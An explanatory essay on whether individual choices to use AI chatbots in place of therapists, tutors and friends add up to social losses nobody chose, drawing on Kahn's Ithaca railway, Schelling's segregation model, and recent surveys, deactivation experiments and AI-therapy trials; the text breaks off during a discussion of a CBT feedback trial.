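# How individual choices to use AI in place of people add up across society

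## How small choices can add up to an outcome nobody chose

A substitution is a single choice to have an artificial intelligence (AI) system do something that a person would otherwise have done. People make such choices because the AI costs less, answers at any hour, or is less embarrassing to talk to. Some psychologists and AI researchers worry that, although each choice may be sensible for the person who makes it, all of them together change how people live with one another in a way nobody decided on. Economists were studying how individual choices can add up to unintended results long before chatbots existed.

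AI use is now common enough for the combined effect of individual choices to matter. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users of its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2026, although people with several accounts or devices may be counted more than once, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*. Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026) reports that 24 percent of U.S. adults used a chatbot daily in February 2026 and 51 percent did not use one.

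### A therapist, a tutor and a friend at midnight

Maytal Eyal, a psychologist, wrote in *Time* about a friend who had stopped seeing her in-person therapist and now worked through her anxiety with Claude, a chatbot from Anthropic. Many more people have never had a therapist. Eyal wrote that more than half of American adults with mental health problems do not get the treatment they need, and she expected AI to fill much of that gap. She feared that this would leave people less connected to one another. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reported on a study in which nearly a third of adults who use generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, advice on coping or other help with their mental health. Among users in severe psychological distress, almost half had done so.

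Suppose a parent pays a university student $40 every Wednesday to help a twelve-year-old with mathematics. An AI tutor costs $20 a month, is available every evening and can explain fractions as many times as the child needs, so the parent stops hiring the student.

Abhigna Yerabati, a 25-year-old in Indiana, is a real example of the person who talks to an AI at midnight. She told her story on WBUR's radio program *Our mental health in the hands of AI*. She had a new master's degree and supportive friends in both the United States and India, but she still felt lonely. She asked ChatGPT to act as her therapist and as the best friend she had never had, named it Bhumi, and spent 540 hours talking to it between the end of October and March. She credits it with making her well. She said that with unlimited money she would see a human therapist too, but she would keep the AI, because a therapist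 is there for an hour or two and she might feel low at 2 a.m.

Among some young people, almost as many take a worry first to an AI as to a friend. *"I Like You Better Than People"* (Kim Da-un, 2026) reports a Korean survey that asked 1,110 Generation Z job seekers whom they turn to first with a worry. Friends were named by 31 percent and generative AI by 26 percent, ahead of family (18 percent), a romantic partner (13 percent) and a professional counselor (4 percent). Young job seekers don't represent Korea as a whole, and the survey didn't measure how many of the 26 percent would have turned to a person if AI had not been available.

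The therapist, the tutor and the friend each fill a role, an ongoing position that one person holds for others. A role consists of many tasks, along with side benefits that nobody asked for. For example, a tutor hired to explain fractions may also notice that the student has stopped mentioning her friends, and may tell her parent. When the parent compares the tutor with an AI, they will probably compare how well each explains fractions, because that is what they were paying for. But cancelling the tutor ends the whole role, including the side benefits.

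### The railway to Ithaca

In the 1950s a passenger railway served Ithaca, a small city in upstate New York. The train was slow and uncomfortable, but it was the only reliable way into town in every season. In good weather people drove, flew or took the bus, and in bad weather they took the train. That left the railway with too few passengers to cover its costs. It closed the line in May 1959, according to Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), and the travelers who had mostly avoided the train were dismayed.

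Alfred Kahn, an economist at Cornell University in Ithaca, used the closure in a 1966 essay, *The Tyranny of Small Decisions*, to explain how people could lose a service they wanted without anyone behaving foolishly. Each traveler made a small decision about one trip, while the railway added up thousands of those trips and made one large decision about whether to run trains at all. No one asked the travelers about that larger decision. Kahn wrote that if a hundred customers each choose some option and the market responds with a change a hundred times as large, the same customers would not necessarily have voted for the change. He attributed the harm to "the narrowness of the contexts" in which customers get to choose.

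A resident who flew out on a clear Tuesday still benefited from knowing that a train would run if it snowed on Friday. Economists call this option value, the worth of having something available whether or not one uses it. Residents paid for the train only when they rode it, so their individual purchases did not reflect this value. It also made no sense for any of them to ride just to support the railway, since one fare could not save the line. Kahn pointed out that each choice of the car was also a vote against having the train next time, made by a traveler who assumed the train would still be there.

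Suppose, for example, that 10,000 residents each value the standby service at $15 a year beyond the fares they pay, and that the railway loses $100,000 a year on the line. The standby service is worth $150,000 a year to the residents in total, so keeping the trains would leave the town $50,000 a year better off. But the railway closes the line because its accounts include the loss and leave out the $150,000.

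If the standby value were $5 each, the total would be $50,000, and closing the line would be right even though everybody was sorry to see it go. Regret alone is therefore weak evidence that a closure was a mistake. Kahn proposed a better test, which was to ask how much each resident would have pledged every year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the service. He counted the closure as a market failure to the extent that the pledge exceeded what the resident actually spent on fares. (Strictly, the pledges together must also cover the railway's loss.) As evidence that people would have pledged more than they spent, he offered an introspective experiment.

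The Ithaca railway is a fairly close parallel to the tutor. Families pay for hours of tutoring, but no one pays for the assurance that a tutor will be available the year a child falls behind. The parallel with friendship is weaker. Ithaca's only railway made a single all-or-nothing decision that everyone noticed, whereas friends don't have to cover costs and can become less available gradually. Someone who never gets calls at midnight may start switching their phone off, which would be harder to notice than a railway closing, though perhaps easier to undo.

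### Schelling's neighbors

Kahn's travelers lost the train even though they wanted it. Thomas Schelling, an economist at Harvard, made the more general point that a pattern in a group need not resemble what any member wants. *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (Schelling, 1971) demonstrates this with an exercise that a reader can repeat on paper in a few minutes.

He took 35 stars and 35 zeros and set them in a row in random order. Each symbol stands for a person, whose neighbors are the four nearest people on either side. Everyone has the same modest demand, that at least half of their neighbors be of their own kind. At the start, 26 of the 70 people are dissatisfied. Going from left to right, each dissatisfied person moves to the nearest spot that meets the demand. When a star moves, the stars near its old spot become a little more outnumbered, and so do the zeros near its new one, so some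 people who were content no longer are. After the first round, eight people are newly dissatisfied. They move in turn, and then everyone is content.

By that point the row has sorted into six solid blocks of about twelve. On average, 81.5 percent of a person's neighbors are of the same kind, although nobody asked for more than half. Thirty of the 70 people have no neighbor of the other kind. Alternating stars and zeros would also have met everyone's demand, but no one was in a position to arrange it. Schelling got a similar result on a board of squares, where the share of like neighbors rose from about half to about four-fifths.

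Schelling wrote that people acting alone often cannot affect the overall result, and "can only affect their own positions within the overall results." The sorted row is also hard to mix again. Where separation is complete and nobody will accept being in too small a minority, a group could restore some mixture by moving together, but no one will move first.

The same lesson applies to AI. If few people call a friend at night ten years from now, an observer could not tell from that alone whether they wanted to stop calling or whether they regret it.

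The exercise proves only that such an outcome is possible. *The Schelling Model* (2012), an online note, highly praises the model as an account of how individual actions can produce what nobody wants, but bluntly warns that it has nothing to do with how racial segregation in America began. Schelling himself left open how much of the separation in American cities came from individual choice and how much from organized discrimination or sorting by income. The same caution applies to tutors and therapists. A school district that buys AI tutoring for every pupil, or an insurer that pays for a chatbot and stops paying for therapy, makes one large decision. If such decisions turn out to explain most of a decline in human tutoring or therapy, then individual choices, such as a parent canceling Wednesday sessions, had little to do with it.

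### The argument in five steps

Applied to AI, the reasoning of Kahn and Schelling becomes an argument with five steps:

1. **The choice is good for the chooser.** It is individually rational, meaning that by the chooser's own standards, and given what the chooser knows, it beats the other options open to them.
2. **It takes a person's place.** Without the AI, a therapist, tutor or friend would have done the thing instead.
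3. **It affects others.** The choice has a spillover, an effect on people who did not make it and whom the chooser does not take into account. Economists say externality.
4. **It spreads and is hard to reverse.** Many people choose alike, perhaps past a tipping point, a level of adoption beyond which further adoption feeds itself.
5. **People would not have chosen the sum.** Had someone asked them about the combined result in advance, as no one asked the travelers of Ithaca, they would have turned it down.

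Any one of these can fail while the other four hold. If an AI tutor hands out answers and the child learns nothing, the parent has made an ordinary mistake that better information might correct, without people having to act together. If Yerabati could not afford a therapist and would not have woken a friend at 2 a.m., she got help without anyone losing a role.

Spillovers do not always occur, and some are welcome. A tutor whom one family no longer hires may have time for another family that had been waiting, and a friend who no longer gets late-night calls may be better company the next day. The habit of turning to AI may also fade if users tire of talking to software and start calling people again. People might even approve of the overall result if they could see it. Human operators once connected telephone calls, for example, and hardly anyone campaigns to bring them back.

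The conclusion of this five-step argument is less certain than any single step. Someone who gives each step a 70 percent chance, and treats the steps as independent, should give the conclusion a chance of about 17 percent (0.7 to the fifth power). The steps are probably linked, though. For instance, effects on others are more likely where AI takes the place of many people, which makes the combined chance higher than 17 percent. The argument may also hold for some roles, such as friends, and fail for others, such as tutors. Some AI researchers go beyond the fifth step and propose that people would also gradually lose influence over society, a hypothesis they call gradual disempowerment.

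### How experiments measure the effects

Suppose a survey finds that people who confide in chatbots are lonelier than people who do not. The chatbots may have made them lonely, or they may have turned to chatbots because they were already lonely. The standard way to find out is to randomly assign some people to get a chatbot and others to go without. With enough participants, the two groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. If they later differ by more than chance would explain, the chatbot caused the difference.

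Researchers measure loneliness with a questionnaire and algebra with a test, so the points on the two scales can't be compared directly. They therefore often report effects in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average; when scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of it. The effect size is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. If test scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and pupils with an AI tutor average 3 points more than pupils without one, the effect is 3/15, or 0.2. That would move a pupil from the middle of the class to ahead of about 58 percent of it. Because the effect size compares averages, 0.2 could mean that every pupil gained 3 points, or that one in five gained 15 and the rest gained nothing.

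When a trial randomly assigns individuals to use AI, its effects on other people are hard to measure. Suppose the people who receive a chatbot stop calling their friends. If some of those friends are in the comparison group, that group becomes lonelier, and the chatbot looks better than it is. If the friends are outside the trial, researchers don't measure the effect on them. Researchers can instead randomly assign whole schools or towns, so that the group they study includes most of the people a choice affects, but they then need many more participants to detect an effect of the same size.

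## Whether AI takes a person's place or adds help that was missing

Whether Abhigna Yerabati's 540 hours with ChatGPT took anything away from her friends depends on what she would have done with those hours otherwise.

Displacement is the drop in what people do for one another caused by AI use, whether or not the user intended it. The displacement rate is the percentage of AI uses in which the user would otherwise have turned to a person. Both depend on what would have happened without AI. Nobody can observe that, so researchers estimate it by asking users, following them for months, or taking AI away from some of them.

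### One hundred midnight conversations

Suppose a man talks to a chatbot at midnight 100 times in a year. Without it, he would have called a friend on 20 of those nights, written in a diary on 30 and done nothing on 50. The displacement rate is 20%, because the chatbot replaced a person only on the nights he would have called a friend. He may not have lost much by skipping the diary. In an experiment with university students described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, talking to a supportive chatbot did no more to reduce loneliness than writing in a journal.

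People can lose much of their contact with friends even if only a small share of their AI conversations replace human ones. Suppose a man would have called friends at midnight 25 times in a year without a chatbot. With one, he has 100 midnight conversations with it, 20 of which replace calls to friends. The displacement rate is only 20 percent, but he now makes five calls instead of 25, a drop of 80 percent. This can happen because a chatbot is free and always available, so people can easily have many more conversations with it than they would ever have had with friends.

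The count also depends on how far ahead one looks. On 10 of the 50 nights when he would have done nothing, he might have brought the problem up with a friend at lunch the next day. If the chatbot has already settled the matter, that conversation disappears too, and the displacement rate rises to 30. On the other hand, the chatbot may sometimes persuade him to ring his sister. If it does so six times, and he would not have rung her otherwise, the net loss is

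100 × 0.30 − 6 = 24 conversations.

A researcher who asked him only what he would have done that night would arrive at 20, missing both the lunches and the sister.

### Direct and incidental displacement

A student stuck on a homework problem may ask ChatGPT instead of texting a classmate, which is direct displacement of a person by AI. If she also stops going to her study group because she can now finish the homework in her room, that is incidental displacement, in which a task that used to involve people no longer does. She went to the group for the answers, and the company was a side benefit. She never asked the AI to keep her company, and if a researcher asked who she would have turned to instead, she might not think of the study group.

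The distinction comes from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They also describe how AI could have the opposite effect, if it lets people finish their work sooner and they spend the time saved with friends. Rachel Wood, a cyberpsychology expert quoted in Haupt's *Stop Letting AI Run Your Social Life*, believes that people are losing contact. She says they now have conversations with chatbots that they used to have with neighbors, at clubs and in faith communities. She gave no figures, and incidental displacement is hard to measure because most of it happens while people are thinking about something else.

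### A waiting list and a rehearsal

Some cases are harder to classify, such as when someone uses a chatbot while waiting to see a psychiatrist. *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* (Grohol, 2026) cites a national study of U.S. psychiatry practices in which only 18.5 percent of psychiatrists could see new patients and the median wait for an in-person appointment was 67 days. If a man joins a waiting list on March 1 and talks to a chatbot every evening until his appointment on May 7, the chatbot doesn't replace the psychiatrist, who had no time for him before then. The conversations count toward the displacement rate only if he would otherwise have talked to someone else, such as his brother.

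Now suppose he feels better by May and cancels. The psychiatrist would have treated him, so for him the chatbot has taken a person's place. But the psychiatrist gives the hour to the next patient on the list, so the total amount of psychiatric care people provide does not fall until the list is empty. Waiting lists are common enough for this to matter. *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider*, a policy brief, reports that about 37 percent of UK adults have turned to chatbots for mental health support, often because of long waits. Friendship does not work this way, because no one else is waiting to talk to the man's brother if the man stops calling him on Tuesdays.

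People who use AI to rehearse a conversation may end up talking to other people more. The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment in which participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, and the other half talked to the AI about something unrelated. Those who had rehearsed were more likely to have the conversation. Elizabeth Dunn, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia and one of the researchers, thinks the main benefit was working out how to begin.

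For these participants, AI use added a human conversation. It may also have removed one, because people often rehearse with a friend before, for example, telling a sister they aren't coming at Christmas. If a friend would otherwise have helped, rehearsing with the AI displaced one conversation and prompted another, leaving the total unchanged. The experiment could not detect this because its comparison group talked to an AI about something else, and nobody in that group was told to call a friend.

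### Users who had, left or could not get a therapist

Surveys show that many people who use AI for mental health concerns also have a therapist, which suggests that AI does not mostly help people who could not get one. Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, surveyed 1,805 U.S. adults aged 18 to 49 in October 2025, using an online panel that does not represent the country. In this sample, 638 used AI for mental health concerns at least once a week. Of the 638, 27 percent were seeing a mental health professional at the time, 53 percent had seen one in the past, and 20 percent never had.

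Ueda and colleagues asked the 511 users with any experience of professional care whether they had seen professionals more or less often since they began using AI for the same purpose:

| AI users | Number | Less often | About the same | More often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now seeing a professional | 172 | 16% | 59% | 26% |
| Saw one only in the past | 339 | 35% | 57% | 9% |
| Both groups together | 511 | 28% | 57% | 14% |

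In the bottom row, about twice as many users cut back their visits to therapists as increased them. AI may have displaced some of those visits, but therapy ends for many reasons. A woman who finished her treatment as planned and later tried a chatbot could truthfully answer "less often" even though the chatbot played no part. The row for people now in therapy avoids this problem, and more of them had increased their visits than had reduced them. But that row leaves out anyone who quit therapy because of AI, so it looks too favorable. The true effect probably lies between the results for the two groups. Heavy users, who typically spent half an hour or more with AI on most days, were the most likely to cut back. Of these users, 51 percent saw professionals less often, although there were only 83 of them.

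The best polling evidence on people who could not get care comes from KFF (2026), a health policy research organization, which surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,343 U.S. adults. Sixteen percent had used AI for information or advice about their mental health in the past year, including 30 percent of the uninsured and 14 percent of the insured. This difference is consistent with AI filling a gap. Among people who had used AI for any kind of health question, 19 percent said a major reason was that they could not afford a provider, and 18 percent that they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. Among users under 30, the figures were 29 and 38 percent. The most common major reason, given by 65 percent of users, was wanting a quick answer.

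KFF found that 42 percent of those who had used AI for mental health later followed up with a professional. Nobody knows how many of the other 58 percent would have seen a professional without AI. If, for example, 50 of every 100 users would not have seen one either way, AI replaced a professional for the remaining eight who didn't follow up.

AI may replace friends more often than therapists. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 U.S. adults who had recently had serious mental health problems and had used AI for emotional support. Seventy-one percent were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both, and only 15 percent had gone without professional care for the whole year. Asked why they turned to AI, 62 percent said they did not want to burden or worry another person, while 31 percent said they could not afford professional help and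 29 percent said they could not get it soon enough. Forty percent said they had no one they trusted to talk to, so many of those worried about being a burden did have someone.

It is hard to say what such people would have done without AI. Someone who doesn't want to burden her friends might have told no one, in which case the AI displaced no one, or she might have held out for a few days and then called a friend. One participant, who looked after a husband with Alzheimer's, was afraid to tell professionals too much because nobody would be there for him if they admitted her to a hospital. Talking to a chatbot may have been her only way to confide without that risk. Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed only people who already used AI, and did not ask them what they would have done instead.

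Other surveys suggest that many patients combine AI with therapy without telling their therapist. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* reports that 42 percent of sampled users were in psychological treatment and that 64 percent of these had not told their therapist about the chatbot. Drexel University (2026) describes a study of Reddit posts in which most users treated AI as a supplement to human therapy. People who post about their AI use may not be typical, but the result fits the pattern among patients now in therapy.

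According to Click2Houston's *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults* (2026), the share of U.S. adolescents and young adults who had sought mental health advice from AI rose from 13.1 to 19.2 percent in a year. About the same share of adolescents, 19.8 percent, were receiving counseling, although the two figures come from different measures. If AI were replacing counselors on a large scale, one would expect counseling to decline as AI use rose, but the number of AI users alone is not enough to tell whether it has.

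### What people use chatbots for

Most chatbot use has little to do with emotional support. In a February 2026 survey, Pew Research Center (2026) found that one in ten U.S. adults used chatbots for emotional support. Among adults under 30, the share was one in five (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). The Next Web (2026) reported from the same research that only 4 percent of adults used chatbots for companionship.

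Emotional conversations make up an even smaller share of messages, because the people who have them also ask about recipes and spreadsheets. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* summarizes a 2025 analysis in which relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9 percent of ChatGPT messages, and games and role-play for 0.4 percent. At 2.5 billion messages a day, 1.9 percent is still about 48 million.

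Personal use in the broader sense of anything outside work, such as planning a holiday, has grown. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports, using OpenAI's numbers, that the work-related share of messages on consumer ChatGPT accounts fell steadily between July 2024 and December 2025. Part of the decline may have come from employees moving to business accounts, which OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) excludes.

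Nearly four in ten people who use AI chatbots for emotional and social reasons have told them things they wouldn't tell other people, according to a poll reported by Newsday. Those disclosures didn't replace conversations with people, unless the relief of making them also stopped users from wanting to call a friend about something else.

Statistics like these sort messages by topic, which is a poor guide to whether AI has taken a person's place. If a man asks ChatGPT how long to roast a chicken, his message falls under practical guidance. Ten years ago he might have called his mother to ask, and she might also have told him that his father's knee was worse. Measuring the loss of such calls requires an experiment.

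### Two weeks without AI

In a deactivation experiment, researchers ask randomly chosen users to give up a technology for a time and compare them with other users. Zhao and colleagues, mostly at Stanford University, ran one with AI assistants between May and July 2026. They recruited 625 U.S. ChatGPT users through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Participants had used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day for at least a month and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Eighty-four percent said they used it most often for productivity. Only 3.2 percent of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection, so any loss of human contact would be mostly incidental or come from asking AI practical questions they might have asked people.

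The researchers assigned 306 participants to go without AI for 14 days and a comparison group of 319 to go without it for one day. They asked the comparison group for one day rather than none so that both groups would abstain, which makes participants less likely to guess what answers the researchers hope for and less likely to drop out of one group than the other. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked each participant's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device. Participants filled out five surveys over the two weeks and the days before and after, along with short daily questionnaires about how many people they had seen and how long they had socialized and worked.

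Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group, which would move a person from the middle of the group to being less lonely than about 54 percent of it. If giving up AI had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 3 times in 100. Participants in the 14-day group also reported more in-person interactions (0.18 standard deviations) and more social support (0.10). The daily questionnaires showed the same pattern, and the gap in the number of interactions widened over the two weeks.

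The evidence on time is weaker. Zhao and colleagues found that time spent socializing increased by 0.13 standard deviations more in the 14-day group over the whole period. This difference was not statistically significant, although the gap between the groups grew significantly from day to day. The groups did not differ detectably in working time, mood, or general well-being.

Two weeks after the experiment ended, when everyone was free to use AI again, the 14-day group was still less lonely than the comparison group, now by 0.16 standard deviations. Its members also said they were using AI less. Records from the 326 participants who shared their ChatGPT data showed a difference in the same direction, but it was far from statistically significant. The 14-day group may have kept up habits it formed while abstaining, such as asking colleagues for advice. People who had managed two weeks without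 AI may also have been inclined to describe themselves as changed.

After the two weeks, the researchers asked the 14-day group how their social interactions had changed and grouped the answers by theme. In 42.3 percent of the answers, participants described little or no change, in 41.5 percent an improvement, and in 8.8 percent a worse or mixed experience. Only 7.7 percent of the answers mentioned turning to people for help or interaction that participants would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. More answers, 18.8 percent, mentioned seeking out interaction in general, and 9.2 percent mentioned free time or fewer distractions from spending less time on their devices.

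The 7.7 percent figure counts people rather than uses, so it is not a displacement rate. Someone who asked his mother for one recipe counts the same as someone who took every question to a colleague for two weeks. The figure may also be too low, because people leave things out of short written answers and may not notice that they have fallen back into an old habit. The answers about devices raise the possibility that any two weeks with less screen time would have had the same effect, whatever people had been doing on their screens. Comparing people who give up AI with people who give up, say, a news site would help show whether the effect comes from giving up AI or from spending less time at a screen.

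The experiment also has limits that matter for an effect this small:

- **Unequal dropout.** The final survey of the two weeks reached 86 percent of the 14-day group and 74 percent of the one-day group. People in the 14-day group earned an $80 bonus for abstaining, compared with $5.71 in the one-day group, and so had more reason to stay. If contented people in the comparison group were the likeliest to leave, those who remained would be lonelier than the original group, and giving up AI would look better than it was.
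- **Paid volunteers.** Everyone had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week. People who depend on it most may have refused, and the effect on them could be larger or smaller. Participants also knew which group they were in.
- **A study sized for larger effects.** Zhao and colleagues planned for an effect of at least 0.3 standard deviations and found one a third as large. The result is compatible with a true effect anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.19. When a study is too small for the effect it is looking for, the estimates that reach statistical significance tend to be too high.
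- **A changed main analysis.** The researchers had registered a plan to compare the last survey with the first. Their main analysis used all the surveys and also adjusted for participants' demographic characteristics. They disclosed the change, and report that an analysis closer to the original plan gave effects of similar size and direction.

About a fifth of those who finished in the 14-day group had used AI at some point when they were not supposed to, so complete abstinence might have had a larger effect. Loneliness fell more among people who had been using ChatGPT for longer, but not among those who used it for more minutes a day. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time. If so, experiments that give chatbots to new users would underestimate displacement.

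Despite these limits, the experiment is good evidence that ordinary, practical AI use displaces some human contact, since chance and prior differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the whole pattern. It is weak evidence of how much contact is displaced. A two-week experiment also can't show how people would live if they had never started using AI, or if their friends and colleagues gave it up too.

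### Following users for a year

Studies that follow users for longer do not randomly assign them. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. Repeated surveys let researchers see whether loneliness or chatbot use rose first.

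Folk and Dunn found that, on a single question about emotional isolation, people who became more isolated went on to use chatbots more for social purposes, and people who increased such use felt more isolated four months later. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected turned to chatbots more, but using chatbots did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

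Their finding that loneliness leads people to use chatbots therefore rests on both measures, while the finding that chatbot use leads to loneliness rests on one question. The order of events doesn't establish the cause either. A man whose marriage is breaking down may start confiding in a chatbot in March and feel isolated in July, both because of the breakup. Folk and Dunn urge caution because the analysis was exploratory. They also measured feelings rather than social contact, and someone can feel lonelier without seeing other people less.

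In Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026), a survey of 496 Americans, 45 percent said chatbots had made no difference to how lonely they felt, 10 percent said chatbots had helped, and 5 percent said they had made things worse. The other 40 percent had never talked to one. People could easily miss an effect as small as the one Zhao and colleagues found in their own lives, so these answers don't rule it out.

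Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, looked at human contact directly. They surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people chat with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were more engaged with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with other people in person. For each standard deviation of additional intensity of chatbot use, in-person time was lower by 0.17 standard deviations. People who spent less time with others also had lower well-being, by about 0.14 standard deviations for each standard deviation of time. Multiplying the two gives the part of the association between chatbot use and well-being that could run through human contact:

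−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02 standard deviations.

This is a very small number. Zhang and colleagues write that less in-person interaction mainly explains the link between chatbot use and lower well-being. In their estimates, though, in-person time accounts for −0.02 of the link, which would be about a quarter. The remaining −0.06 is not statistically significant.

A more basic difficulty is that Zhang and colleagues measured in-person time only in the second survey, so they could not check whether it had fallen. The chatbots may have displaced friends, or people with few friends nearby may have spent more time with chatbots, as Folk and Dunn's results would suggest. Also, 63 percent of the original participants did not return. Many had left the recruitment site, but those who did return had been less intensive users and had reported lower well-being at the start. The researchers corrected for such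 differences statistically, but the correction is only as good as the information they had about the people who left.

Zhang and colleagues studied people who use chatbots for company rather than for work, and found an effect in the same direction as the deactivation experiment. Their findings don't show whether chatbots displace friends.

### What happened to the internet paradox

Researchers studied a similar question about the internet in the 1990s. In 1995 and 1996, Robert Kraut of Carnegie Mellon University and his colleagues gave computers and internet access to 93 families in Pittsburgh and followed them for one to two years. In 1998, the team reported that those who used the internet more became less involved with other people, lonelier and more depressed. They called this a paradox because the families used the internet mainly to communicate.

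When the team surveyed 208 members of these families a third time, most of the effects had disappeared. *Internet Evolution and Social Impact* (Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues) reports that internet use no longer predicted greater loneliness in the later period and was now associated with a decline in depressive symptoms. Only the association with stress persisted. *Internet Paradox Revisited* (Kraut, Kiesler and colleagues, 2002) presents this follow-up alongside a new study of people who had bought a computer or television in 1998. In this group, those who used the internet more gained larger social circles and spent more time face to face with friends and family.

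The new study also found that watching television was the only home activity that declined overall as people went online. Time online therefore seems to have come mostly from television viewing, much as a midnight conversation with a chatbot might replace scrolling through videos.

But the averages hid a difference between outgoing people, who became less lonely if they used the internet more, and introverts, who became lonelier. The same could be true of chatbots. Grohol distinguishes people whom AI helps return to human company from people who use it to withdraw from others, and an average effect near zero could include many of both.

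Kiesler and colleagues could not tell whether the early effects faded because the families had learned to use the internet better or because the internet had improved. In 1995 few of the families' friends and relatives were online, but by 1998 many more were. The researchers had also tried to run a randomized experiment, offering free internet service to half of the computer buyers. Within six months, 84 percent of the other half had gone online on their own, which ruined the comparison. As fewer people go without AI, researchers studying it face the same difficulty, which is one reason to take AI away from users instead. Kraut is a co-author of both the deactivation experiment and the Character.AI study.

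Human contact was also declining before chatbots became common. The Association for Psychological Science describes an analysis of audio recordings from over 2,000 people, in which the number of words spoken per day fell by an average of 338 each year between 2005 and 2019, a total decline of 28 percent. A researcher who found that people talk less in 2026 than in 2019 would have to account for this earlier decline before attributing the difference to AI.

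The internet's early effects may be a poor guide to AI in one respect. As more people went online, families could exchange email with more of their friends and relatives, but a chatbot does not become a way to reach friends when they start using it too. If its effects on human contact fade, it will have to be for other reasons, such as users tiring of it or learning to use it to prepare for conversations with people.

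## Whether choosing AI is good for the person who chooses

Someone who sees less of other people because of AI may still be better off. The first step of the argument holds that the choice is individually rational. Whether it is can depend on when one asks, so it helps to separate three tests:

- **At the time.** The option looks best to the chooser at the moment of choosing.
- **Looking back.** The chooser still endorses the choice after living with the results.
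- **Over the series.** All the choices of this kind, taken together, leave the chooser better off than a different habit would have.

Suppose the twelve-year-old whose parent canceled the Wednesday tutor asks an AI for help with fractions every evening. She finishes her homework in ten minutes, so asking the AI looks best at the time. In April her parent sees perfect homework grades and is glad to have switched. In June she takes an exam without AI and scores 60 percent, when she would have scored 75 after a year with the tutor. The choice passes the first two tests and fails the third. Her parent may never find out, because nobody sees the score she would have gotten with the tutor. Endorsement can mislead in other ways too, since users sometimes give higher ratings to conversations that may undermine their judgment.

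Many people keep choosing chatbots, which is good evidence that the choice often passes the first test. Researchers can check the second by asking users. Checking the third usually requires an experiment with the right comparison group. A chatbot might help a patient more than a waiting list but less than a therapist. It would then be a good choice for the man whose psychiatrist cannot see him until May 7, but a poor one for a woman who gives up a therapist she likes.

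### AI therapy compared with waiting and with people

Dartmouth researchers ran the first clinical trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, in *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults who had depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned participants to use the chatbot, Therabot, or to go on a waiting list. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reported that symptoms of all three conditions improved more in the Therabot group than in the waiting-list group.

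*What 2026 Research Says About AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a blog post from a company that promotes therapist-led tools, reports that symptoms among Therabot users fell over eight weeks by about 51 percent for depression, 31 percent for anxiety and 19 percent for eating concerns. Therabot probably did not cause all of the improvement, because many people feel somewhat better after a few weeks on a waiting list. If depression symptoms fell by 20 percent among people waiting, for instance, Therabot would account for 31 of the 51 percentage points.

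According to the same post, staff stepped in 15 times because users had suicidal thoughts and 13 times to correct medical advice that Therabot should not have given. The trial therefore tested a chatbot supervised by people, while someone confiding in an ordinary chatbot has no such supervision. Participants told the Dartmouth researchers that they could trust Therabot and communicate with it about as well as with a mental health professional. But the trial had no group with a human therapist, so it cannot show whether Therabot works as well as one.

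Two trials published in 2026 did include human help. In one, *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 995 distressed university students in Israel to an AI platform, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. After 12 weeks, anxiety on a 21-point scale had fallen by 2.17 points more with the AI than with group therapy, and by 2.15 points more with the AI than on the waiting list. The AI therefore outperformed a human treatment that did no more for anxiety than waiting did.

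The AI group's well-being scores finished 9.2 points ahead of the waiting list on a 100-point scale and 5.7 points ahead of group therapy, so group therapy finished about 3.5 points ahead of the waiting list. Depression fell by two points more with the AI than on the waiting list, and symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ among the three groups. Students in group therapy shared a therapist, so the trial doesn't show how the AI would compare with a weekly hour of individual therapy.

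Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026), in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, compared AI and people more directly, but on a narrower task. Cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT) teaches people to notice and test the thoughts and habits that keep their anxiety going. Patients with social anxiety worked through nine weekly online modules by themselves, and about once a week they received feedback on their exercises, written by either a person or an AI. A licensed psychologist read every AI message before it was sent and never changed one.

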